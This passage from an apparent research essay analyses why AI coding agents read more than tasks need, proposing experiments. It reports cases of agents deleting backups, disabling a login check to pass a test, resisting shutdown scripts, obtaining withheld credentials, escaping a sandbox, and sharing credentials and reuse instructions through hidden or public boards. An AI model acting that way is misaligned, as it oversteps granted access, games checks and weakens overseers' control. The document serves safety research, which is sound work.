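The evidence is also mainly about changes agents make, rather than what they read. In the most prominent cases, agents deleted the only backup of production credentials during a tidy-up, or disabled a login check to make a test pass. As in SNARE, reading counts only if the agent opens something marked as sensitive, such as the shell history. In one such case, a user asked GLM-4.6 in Claude Code to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searched the shell history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment.

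A harness that prevents unwanted changes may do less to prevent unwanted reading. In a repeat of the benchmark, agents in OpenHands overreached in 2.3% of all runs but in 10% of runs designed to tempt them into hoarding credentials. For Gemini CLI, the figures were 12.9% and 9.3%. The 10% figure comes from only about 60 runs and includes copying credentials as well as reading them.

### A precedent from shutdown resistance

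Researchers have already had a similar argument about another supposed case of instrumental convergence. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, found that some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, even when explicitly told not to (summarised in its *Help keep AI under human control*). Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so it looked as if the models might be trying to preserve themselves.

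Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argued for a simpler explanation. They used a similar setup, in which an agent requests maths problems one at a time and must submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut down the machine, so making that request would mean failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often it made the request immediately. It did so in 7% of runs with no instructions about shutdown, and in 84% when told in advance that it must comply. When told that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions, it complied in every run, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied in every run when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the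 clarified prompts.

Much of the behaviour that disappeared was investigation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any detour as non-compliance, and the agents' detours included listing files and trying to read the shutdown script. So in this setup, the agent stopped investigating once the prompt made clear which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

Palisade had also tried clearer prompts, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested those prompts and found them less effective than their own. Palisade replied that some models still resisted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's exact wording. It also said it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to finish their task. In a February 2026 robot test, Palisade again found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced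 resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

The remaining disagreement is about what it means when a prompt removes a behaviour. In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one commenter argued that the models may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful but cared more about following instructions. Another distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where an agent resists shutdown because it would stop it from finishing its current task, from a general tendency that training instils and that appears in any context. The experiments are consistent with the narrow kind but give little evidence for the general one.

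The same distinction applies to over-investigation. Suppose a clearer prompt stopped the agent from opening the credentials file. The modest version of the goal-based view could explain this easily, because an agent that wants to do what the user asked should read less when the user asks it to. The strong version would be harder to reconcile with this result, though it could still be true if the agent's wider interest in information was weaker than its interest in obeying.

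Palisade also pointed out that enough searching can turn up a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour. A single prompt that stops agents from over-investigating would therefore be weak evidence without a record of how many others its author had tried. Rajamanoharan and Nanda revised their wording after seeing how Gemini misread it, but the revised prompts then worked on two models they hadn't used for the revision.

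### What prompts leave unexplained

Prompts can explain why an agent reads more in one run than in another, but several findings suggest that agents do some surplus reading even when nobody has encouraged it. In *ContextBench*, models in the same harness differed greatly in how much surplus code they read. In Ye and colleagues' training runs, the number of read and search requests before the first edit rose by almost half, and changes in the instructions are unlikely to explain the rise. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents took about 31 steps without an instruction file and about 35 with one. Many of those 31 steps were necessary, and the harnesses still had their own system prompts, so the amount of unprompted surplus reading must be smaller than this comparison suggests.

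A defender of the prompt-based view could reply that models absorb instructions during training. If a developer trains a model in its own harness, with a system prompt that says to explore first, the model may keep exploring after the developer deletes that instruction. But then the prompt causes the habit and the habit causes the reading, so the explanation is a version of trained thoroughness or of the orientation habit.

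In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, so these models evidently didn't need most of the old instructions to do the work. The number of files they opened before and after the change would indicate how much of their reading had depended on the prompt, but Anthropic published only the performance results.

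### How to measure the baseline

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. The paper recommends that researchers use control conditions and clearly state the more mundane explanations. For over-investigation, the mundane explanation is that the agent reads so much because its prompt suggests it should.

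A researcher could test this by giving the same agent the same repairs under several prompts. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Prompt | Contents | Surplus files per run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The user's request and how to call the tools | 5 |
| Neutral | Ordinary instructions on tools, style and output, with nothing about how much to read | 6 |
| Restrictive | The neutral prompt and "read only what this repair needs" | 2 |
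| Exploratory | The neutral prompt and "investigate the project before you act" | 10 |

With these results, the instruction to explore would account for four of the ten surplus files, leaving a baseline of about six. The minimal prompt shows whether ordinary instructions subtly encourage exploration. It can't replace the neutral prompt, because an agent with almost no instructions might look around just to find out what people expect of it.

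The restrictive prompt measures how well developers can control the behaviour. The drop from six files to two doesn't show that the neutral prompt caused the agent to read the other four, since that prompt didn't include an instruction to read them. The researcher should also check whether the agent still succeeds as often, because if it fails more repairs under the restrictive prompt, some of the reading it skipped was useful.

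Everything else should stay the same, including the tools, the effort setting and the approval rules. A harness as small as Mini-SWE-Agent would work well, because the researcher could see all the text the model receives. The repositories should contain no instruction files or saved memories, and some should include a credentials file that the repair doesn't need. In some tasks the fault should be obvious from the failing test, so there is little reason to read further. The researcher should count surplus files twice, once with hindsight and once by what the agent knew at the time. The second count could cover the files the agent opens after it has correctly identified the fault.

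Researchers should fix the prompts in advance, for the reason Palisade gave, and test several wordings of each to see whether the result depends on a particular phrase. The experiment would also need many tasks. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point change in success takes about 120 to 200, so a smaller study could easily miss a real drop under the restrictive prompt.

If surplus reading almost disappeared under both the minimal and the neutral prompt, in models from several companies, prompts would explain most over-investigation. If a lot of surplus reading remained, that would rule out this explanation, but it wouldn't show whether habit or goals were responsible, because both predict that agents will read more than they need without encouragement. To separate those two, researchers would have to keep the prompt constant and vary how useful the files are and how much effort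 it takes to open them.

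## Whether agents' reading follows usefulness and cost

On an ordinary task, an agent that reads from habit and an agent that reads for a purpose can leave the same trajectory. They should behave differently when the task changes, because only the agent with a purpose has a reason to adjust. The explanations predict roughly the following:

| What changes | Goal-based | Trained thoroughness | Orientation habit | Prompts and software |
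|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads become expensive | Drops the least useful reads first | Keeps checking | Keeps its opening survey | Reads less only if the instructions or settings change too |
| The agent already knows the answer | Reads little more | Still checks, even after the repair | Still surveys before editing | Reads on if its instructions say to |
| The work moves from code to invoices | Reads wherever it lacks information | Checks as much as before | Surveys much less | Reads as much as the new instructions encourage |
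| The prompt no longer encourages exploration | Still reads what the task needs | Some surplus remains | Some surplus remains | The surplus mostly disappears |
| Something unexpected but useful turns up | Opens it and uses it | Opens it, but may not use it | Passes over it unless the routine covers it | Opens it if told to look at everything |

The goal-based column describes the modest version of that view, in which agents read only to complete the assigned task. A real agent could mix these patterns, for example by surveying a project out of habit and then choosing carefully what to read next.

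### Systems that adapt when consequences change

The table relies on the idea that a system with a goal would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

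Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, a mouse that knew this and wanted cheese would go left, while a mouse that had only learned to go right would keep going right. Nobody could tell the two mice apart before the cheese moved. Likewise, one trajectory in which an agent opens the test log can't show whether it did so because the log was useful.

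Whether a system is an agent in this sense can depend on whether we include the process that made it. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most RL systems, where the trained policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt, but the training process does. This distinction closely matches the one between convergence by planning and convergence by selection. If a model surveys every repository because surveys helped in training, the goal-directedness is mostly in the training process.

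Language models are a harder case because they can respond to new information in a prompt even though their weights are fixed. For a test to be fair, the experimenter therefore has to tell the agent that the cost or usefulness of reading a file has changed, or let it find out during the run.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For one choice between two actions, their score is

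$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi'(a\mid s)\big]-\log\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $a$ is its action and $s$ is what it observes. Each alternative $\pi'$ models a system that pursues the utility function $U$ with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible.

To apply this to reading, suppose that half of all files are useful and the agent can tell which. It gets +1 for reading a useful file or skipping a useless one, and −1 otherwise. An agent that always chooses correctly scores 0.69, the maximum. An agent that reads 90% of the useful files and 30% of the useless ones is right 80% of the time and scores 0.19. An agent that reads everything scores 0, because assuming that it cares about usefulness predicts its choices no better than a coin toss.

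MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is always zero for a goal that the system's choices can't affect. Reading the credentials file has no effect on the date-parsing test, so reading it, however regularly, can't be evidence that an agent is trying to make the test pass.

A high score means only that the goal predicts behaviour better than chance, and a habit might predict it equally well. An agent that had learned to open every file with "log" in its name would score highly in a project where the logs were useful. A researcher could tell the habit from the goal only by testing the agent in a project where the logs weren't useful.

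A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its own abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. If random choices gave 15 cm on average, full use of the agent's measuring ability gave 18 cm, and the agent averaged 17 cm, its score would be two thirds.

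Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but didn't. The newest of these models dates from February 2025, and the main results don't cover reasoning models. Still, these agents investigated too little, which is the opposite of what a general drive to gather information would produce. Everitt and colleagues also point out that some weaker models took many measurements only because they were stuck repeating themselves. A large number of file reads could likewise come from repetition rather than a drive to gather information.

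Another experiment comes closer to the credentials file. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Usefulness therefore made a large difference, but it doesn't explain every pickup. The agent could see the whole grid, so it had no reason to keep a key in case a door appeared. Some of the pickups may have happened because the key was on the agent's path, but 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the useless key. A learned association between keys and progress seems to explain this better than planning does.

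### Solutions left in plain sight

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use something valuable that they weren't looking for. The researchers placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, a method they call solution injection. For the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and the software repairs of SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars, an extra command returned the complete solution, as its help text stated.

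The researchers counted a discovery when the output of an agent's command revealed the solution, usually by showing its name. They counted an interaction when the agent referred to the solution in a command, for example to open or run it. Each agent attempted each task ten times.

| Benchmark | Attempts with a discovery | Attempts with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
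| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on command-line tasks. The gap was widest on AppWorld, where the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts and the model used the command in 0.5%.

On the two benchmarks with solution files, an agent that ignored its discovery had usually left one promising file unopened. By any reasonable estimate of the value of information, that file was one of the best it could have read. Agents that read too much can evidently also skip the file that would let them complete the task.

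Engländer and colleagues conclude that even the best configurations ignore discovered solutions in most runs. This is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the Cohere model interacted with the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which they discovered it.

Several conditions affected how often agents followed up on a discovery:

- **Reasoning effort.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with 18% of the solutions it discovered at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, its interaction rate across all attempts rose from 0.8% at low effort to 17.4% at high. On AppWorld, it stayed below 1%.
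- **Tools.** Agents in the SWE-Bench tests had either just a command line or a command line and a file editor. The editor lowered the interaction rate after a discovery in all four combinations of model and harness. In the largest drop for gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 18% to 9%.
- **Prompts.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of attempts with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore first and 37% when told to investigate every file it discovered. Its success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, also rose from 40.0% to 44.5%.
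- **Narrow fine-tuning.** A version of the Cohere model trained on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on more varied command-line tasks. The AppWorld version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the other version did slightly better when given ten attempts.

The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to follow up on surprises, including removing and restoring files in the middle of a run. None of them raised the interaction rate.

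### Why the agents ignored the solutions

Habit would explain the results fairly well. An agent may list the directory because that is how it starts every task, then take its next usual step without considering what the list contains. The effect of the editor fits this explanation, since a familiar tool could prompt a familiar way of working. The effect of file names fits too. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of attempts. The rate was 7.0% when the file had a name indicating that it solved this specific task and that the agent should read it first. An agent that chose files by their likely usefulness should have interacted with the more explicitly named file far more often.

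But these results don't suggest a habit of opening everything. When the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file called README.md, the interaction rate was 37.5%, almost the same as for solution.sh. Agents routinely open README files, and the prompt told this one to investigate every file it found, so trained thoroughness should have produced a much higher rate.

The agents might instead have been reluctant to use a leaked answer. Engländer and colleagues used a judge model to check the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. No agent was found to suspect a trap, and the share of cases in which an agent stated a preference for its own approach never exceeded 4.9%. An agent can hold back without giving a reason, and in 45% of the discoveries it ignored on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and moved on. However, the interaction rate rose from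 37% to 53% when the agent received a message at the moment of discovery prompting it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. The message gave no permission to use the answer, so inattention seems a better explanation than reluctance. Reluctance could matter more in models with stronger training against cheating.

Weaknesses in these particular models could also be responsible, since the study didn't include the leading closed models. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in a wider range of models in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They changed the environments of command-line tasks so that a previously successful strategy failed, for example by making a directory read-only. Agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out the cause and revise their plan. On Terminal-Bench 2, gpt-oss-120b's success rate fell from 28.0% to 13.3%,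 while GPT-5.5's fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%.

The comparison is biased in favor of GPT-5.5, because the researchers used that model to create the changed tasks and kept only those it could sometimes solve. Even so, its success rate on another set of tasks fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Stronger models therefore probably fail to act on unexpected evidence less often, but they still sometimes fail.

Longer reasoning made the agent more likely to use the solutions it discovered, which gives the goal-based view some support, since it means some of the agent's choices probably depend on what a discovery is good for. This happened on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, reasoning may just have helped the agent obey the instruction to investigate every file, but SWE-Bench used a different prompt. Even at high effort, gpt-oss-120b ignored more than half of the solutions it discovered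 on Terminal-Bench and more than 80% on SWE-Bench. Reasoning seems to make the agent's reading depend more on usefulness, but much of its reading still follows a routine.

### When information has a price

*CARE-PO* (2026) points out that extra exploration is rational for an agent if training rewards only correct final answers. We can learn more from tasks in which the agent itself loses something by exploring.

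Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave such tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the simplest, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately, or check a box first and have its final reward multiplied by a discount factor. With only two boxes, one check would always reveal the answer, so if the factor is 0.7, the agent should check when its best guess has less than a 70% chance of being right, and otherwise guess.

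When the model knew the probability for each box and could reason before acting, it matched the researchers' reference strategy 94% of the time. Without the probabilities, it matched 23% of the time, but nobody could choose well without them. When it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it matched only 20% of the time. So the model could judge whether more information was worth getting, but only by reasoning explicitly.

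In a more realistic task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its exact format, though the file's name gave some clues. It could test one property of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each action reduced the final reward, and the researchers varied the relative sizes of these reductions. For example, if a test preserved 80% of the reward, running the code preserved between 41% and 89%, depending on the setting. An agent that responded to these differences would often run its code first when doing so reduced the reward only a little.

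Neither the untrained model nor a version trained with RL on the discounted reward ran code first in any setting, though the trained version ran fewer tests per task (2.13 instead of 2.67). Penalizing tests in training therefore shortened the routine but didn't teach the agent when to skip it. When the researchers supplied estimates of how likely each format was, the agent began to run code first in the settings where that made sense. After training, the estimates raised the average reward only from 0.259 to 0.268, so testing first was a reasonably good habit.

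Telling an agent that information is expensive can reduce useful tool calls as well as unnecessary ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that ranged from easy to nearly impossible without a tool. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. A prompt that called tools expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, saving one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Sun and colleagues say that this pattern holds across model sizes, but Llama-3.3-70B looks different in their figures. It cut the most calls on easy tasks and lost almost no accuracy on hard ones, which is closer to what the goal-based view predicts.

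A model may also misjudge when it needs a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that models often act as if their need for a tool were different from what it is, which leads to costly overuse. An agent could therefore read far too much while trying to read only what is useful.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that had to repair small programs. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of about 1,500 tokens, but nothing enforced it. Agents used 9,281 tokens on average, compared with 10,088 when the prompt didn't mention a budget. They had few ways to use fewer tokens, because the harness expected a complete program on every turn.

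When the harness did enforce the budget, agents told about it repaired 2.8 percentage points fewer programs than agents whose prompt contained an unrelated sentence of the same length (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). The unrelated sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points over having no extra sentence. Any experiment that tells agents about a budget therefore needs a similar control. Without one, researchers could mistake the effect of an extra sentence for the effect of the budget.

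### Whether agents investigate or only sample

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents only draw varied actions from a fixed distribution, which falls short of real investigation. On their account, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the run, chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn, and retains the improvement after the original observations have left its context. They cite solution injection as evidence that agents find information but fail to act on it.

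An obvious objection is that what an agent reads does change what it does next. The paper accepts that this may count as improving predictions during a run, but argues that the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn. That is hard to establish from outside the agent. For systems whose computation happens inside a network, the paper concludes only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent, which is weaker than its main claim.

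Even if Amayuelas and colleagues are right, their argument doesn't refute the modest goal-based view. An agent that opens the test log only to fix the bug isn't curious by their definition, since the task drives its choice. Bostrom's argument for information seeking doesn't require curiosity either.

"Sampling" also seems a poor description of what these agents do. Qwen3-8B ran a test before its code in every price setting, which is more like a fixed routine than a random draw. Engländer and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, had almost no effect on whether gpt-oss-120b followed up on a solution.

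The paper usefully suggests testing whether an agent prefers the more informative actions among those that are about equally good for the task. If it does, it may value information for more than the task at hand.

### An experiment on price and usefulness

None of these studies varied both the usefulness of ordinary files and the price of reading them in a coding task. A researcher could do this with the date-parsing bug. Besides the parser and the failing test, the project would contain six files. One of them, the test log, would show the cause of the bug. The other five, including the credentials file, would be irrelevant to the repair, and their names would make this reasonably clear.

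The experiment would vary two conditions and test every combination. The agent either can read without limit or has a limited number of commands, enough for the repair and one extra file, with each read using some of them. The prompt either leaves the cause open or correctly states that the parser swaps day and month. Limiting commands is better than just telling the agent that reads use a lot of resources, because the limit gives an agent that wants to finish the repair its own reason to read less.

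This table shows how many of the six files different kinds of agent would ideally open. The figures are predictions for simplified cases, not results:

| Kind of agent | Free, cause unknown | Priced, cause unknown | Free, cause given | Priced, cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs usefulness against price | 1–6 | 1 (the log) | 0–6 | 0 |
| Reads out of habit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cuts all reading when it has a price | 6 | 2, of any kind | 6 | 2, of any kind |

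When reading doesn't use up commands, a goal-driven agent loses nothing by opening useless files, so its reading reveals little. The conditions in which reading does use up commands are more informative. There, a goal-driven agent should open the log when it doesn't know the cause and skip it when it does. An agent with a strong reading habit would keep reading even if that left too few commands for the repair. An agent that cut all its reading would be responding to the loss of commands without considering which files it still needed.

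If the results favoured habit, the timing of the surplus reads would help show whether it was an orientation habit or trained thoroughness. Every run should use the neutral system prompt. If surplus reading almost disappeared under that prompt even when reading carried no penalty, the prompt-based explanation would gain the most support.

When a condition leaves out the sentence about the cause or the one about the command limit, the researcher should replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length. The researcher should also test several levels of reasoning effort and include the strongest current models. The results would suggest planning if agents became more selective as they reasoned more, but not if they merely read more.

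Some runs could include a tested repair in a file the agent has no reason to expect. The prompt in those runs should state that the agent may reuse anything in the project, so that reluctance to use a leaked answer can't explain a failure to open the file.

If an agent skipped the other irrelevant files once reading left it with fewer commands, but still opened the credentials, none of the patterns in the table would fit. It would be acting as if the credentials had some use beyond the repair.

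## Whether agents gather information useful beyond the task

The strong version of the goal-based view claims that agents do some open-ended information seeking, so its supporters have to show that agents prefer information with uses beyond the assigned task. An agent that skipped useless files once reading carried a penalty, but still opened files containing credentials, would be stronger evidence than any so far. Most of the existing evidence comes from incidents that nobody designed to test for this preference.

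### What later use is worth

If an agent expects to work in $K$ more sessions, a file's value for those sessions is roughly

$$V_{\text{later}}(F)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,m_k\,g_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that session $k$ offers a use for the contents, $m_k$ is the probability that the contents are still available then, and $g_k$ is how much the agent now values that use, on a scale where a successful repair is worth 1.

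Suppose a database password has a 2% chance of being useful in any later session, the agent's notes have a 50% chance of surviving, and using the password would be worth 0.5. Each later session then adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the value of reading the file that contains the password. If reading the file has a downside of 0.01, an agent that expects one more session should skip it, while an agent that expects ten should read it, because the expected benefit is then 0.05.

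If the harness erases everything between sessions, $m_k$ is zero and the password has no later value, regardless of the agent's goals. Even with perfect memory, the password has no later value if the agent's goals are limited to its current task, because $g_k$ is then zero. Memory and repeated deployment therefore give an agent the opportunity to benefit from hoarding information, but they don't give it goals beyond the current task. A very long run creates a similar opportunity, since the agent can use what it read on Monday for a different part of the job on Thursday.

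Training could give agents a motive to gather information beyond what a task requires. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) warns that rewarding long-range planning could in theory lead to instrumental power-seeking, even if every reward in training was for a harmless outcome. Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model the document covers, to score each of its RL environments out of 100 for incentives to seek power or pursue goals in the wider world, including whether accumulating information could improve performance. None of the environments it scored got above 18. It repeatedly failed to evaluate another 0.3%, which staff checked by hand. This is some evidence that training didn't directly reward hoarding information, but weaker evidence about the risk from long-range planning, which might not be visible in any single environment.

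### Four signs of a wider interest

Several observations would suggest that an agent wants information for more than its task, though each has other possible explanations:

| Sign | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| The agent opens credentials, permission lists and notes about monitoring more often than equally accessible irrelevant files | The task seems to need access, or training rewarded finding keys |
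| It has the same preference when its assigned goal is unrelated, such as translating a leaflet | A learned attraction to keys carries over to other work |
| It keeps reading after it has finished the task | It is making final checks, or continuing the pattern of its earlier actions |
| It stores what it found and later uses it for another goal | Its instructions tell it to keep notes and reuse them |

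The most convincing evidence that agents gather information useful beyond the task would be an agent saving information and reusing it later, especially for a goal nobody had assigned. An agent has far fewer reasons to save someone else's password, for example, than to open a file.

### Searches for missing access

Anthropic describes the most relevant searches in its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Earlier versions of the model searched for credentials during internal use. In several cases they obtained keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including keys for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own models.

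Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to solve its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. It later reached a similar conclusion about the security incidents it reported in September. Its monitoring data support this reading. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, and were most common when the agent lacked access that its task required or when a bug or outage blocked it. For example, an agent without a GitHub login sometimes looked for one. If an agent were collecting keys for general use, we would expect it to search even when it already had all the access it needed.

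Anthropic found similar evidence in training. It reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts and found that the model got past network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task.

However, these counts could easily miss the behaviour in the date-parsing example. An agent that opens a readable credentials file hasn't got around any restriction, so a monitor looking for attempts to get around restrictions might not flag it. An agent that needs a login now may also value having it later, and the search alone can't show whether later use was part of the reason for it.

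Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is much less likely to have concerning tendencies that the model hid or that testing failed to elicit than to have no such tendencies, partly because the model is poor at keeping secrets. Anthropic holds this view with moderate confidence, which is less than it had for earlier models.

One incident fits the task-based reading less well. A simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded. But the agent was giving information away, so the episode doesn't support the idea that agents hoard it.

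Mythos Preview also over-investigates in a more mundane way. When Anthropic scored it for six qualities on more than 100 coding tasks, it scored lowest on efficiency, mainly because it explored too much when many reference files were available. It could do this without being attracted to credentials.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider collection of cases from the research organisation METR, supports a similar conclusion. It covers 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, each scored for overreach and deception. Of these, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

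METR's overall finding is that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived in order to finish, or to appear to finish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that, outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no egregious actions by agents to gain long-term power. This counts against the strong version in its most alarming form, but there are three reasons not to lean on it heavily:

- Thirteen of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's own reporting on Mythos Preview, so the catalogue is only partly independent evidence.
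- Another 18 come from METR's capability evaluations. An evaluation usually ends when the agent submits its answer, so those agents probably had little use for anything they might have saved.
- METR collected conspicuous misbehaviour. An agent that reads a password and does nothing with it wouldn't qualify.

METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic thinks it somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would attempt this just to get around a permission or rate limit during a task, so the motive needn't be a long-term goal. An agent could therefore gain access for a single task and still have it after the task ends.

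### Materials that outlast a run

In the summer of 2026, agents left behind materials that later agents used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, identifies 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

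One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and Mythos 5 may overstep less often than nine times in 43 if every run is isolated. The agents also didn't need a memory feature, since a public website served the same purpose. Deleting an agent's notes doesn't bring $m_k$ in the formula above to zero if the agent can write to the internet.

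The assigned task explains most of this behavior. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the challenge, and the agents that reused the materials had been given the same challenge. In the most serious case, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project. They had to approve the malicious code it was trying to insert, which could explain the research without any interest in oversight.

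The instructions for later agents are harder to explain, because an agent gains nothing from them once its run has ended. The agent may have expected help from agents running at the same time. Or it may have wanted someone to solve the challenge, even after its own run ended. It would then have been planning further ahead than the modest version of the goal-based view assumes, but still with no goal beyond the one AISI had assigned.

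AISI's set-up also made overreach more likely. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. The misconfigured prompt can't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

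Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a closer case of storing credentials. According to OpenAI researchers, agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board, where they shared credentials, exploits and assignments over several weeks. When OpenAI revoked the credentials and deleted the board, the agents built another and carried on.

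Here, agents stored and reused information on a larger scale than in AISI's runs. This would support the strong version if they saved credentials that their assignments gave them no reason to want, but only the modest version if they were pooling whatever would help with their assigned exercises. The article doesn't describe the individual assignments, so we can't tell which it was.

Two researchers quoted in the same article disagree about what such incidents mean. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says of AISI's result, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful. Both could be right, because an agent can pursue an assigned goal in a persistent and dangerous way.

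Anthropic expects that monitoring would usually expose an attempt to spread a complex plan among hundreds of its agents, because the plan would have to pass through text that people or other models check. A password takes up only one line, so this argument is less reassuring about hoarded credentials than about complex plans.

### Whether a means can become an end

The strong version assumes that the agent has a wider goal, which could grow out of the task itself. An agent that gathers information for long enough as a means might start to value it as an end, a process some researchers call intrinsification. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of this in a simulated investment fund.

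The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It had instructions to maximise profits first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters. Arike and colleagues then measured goal drift over the next ten quarters by checking whether the agent bought the wrong stocks and whether it failed to sell the ones it had bought for profit.

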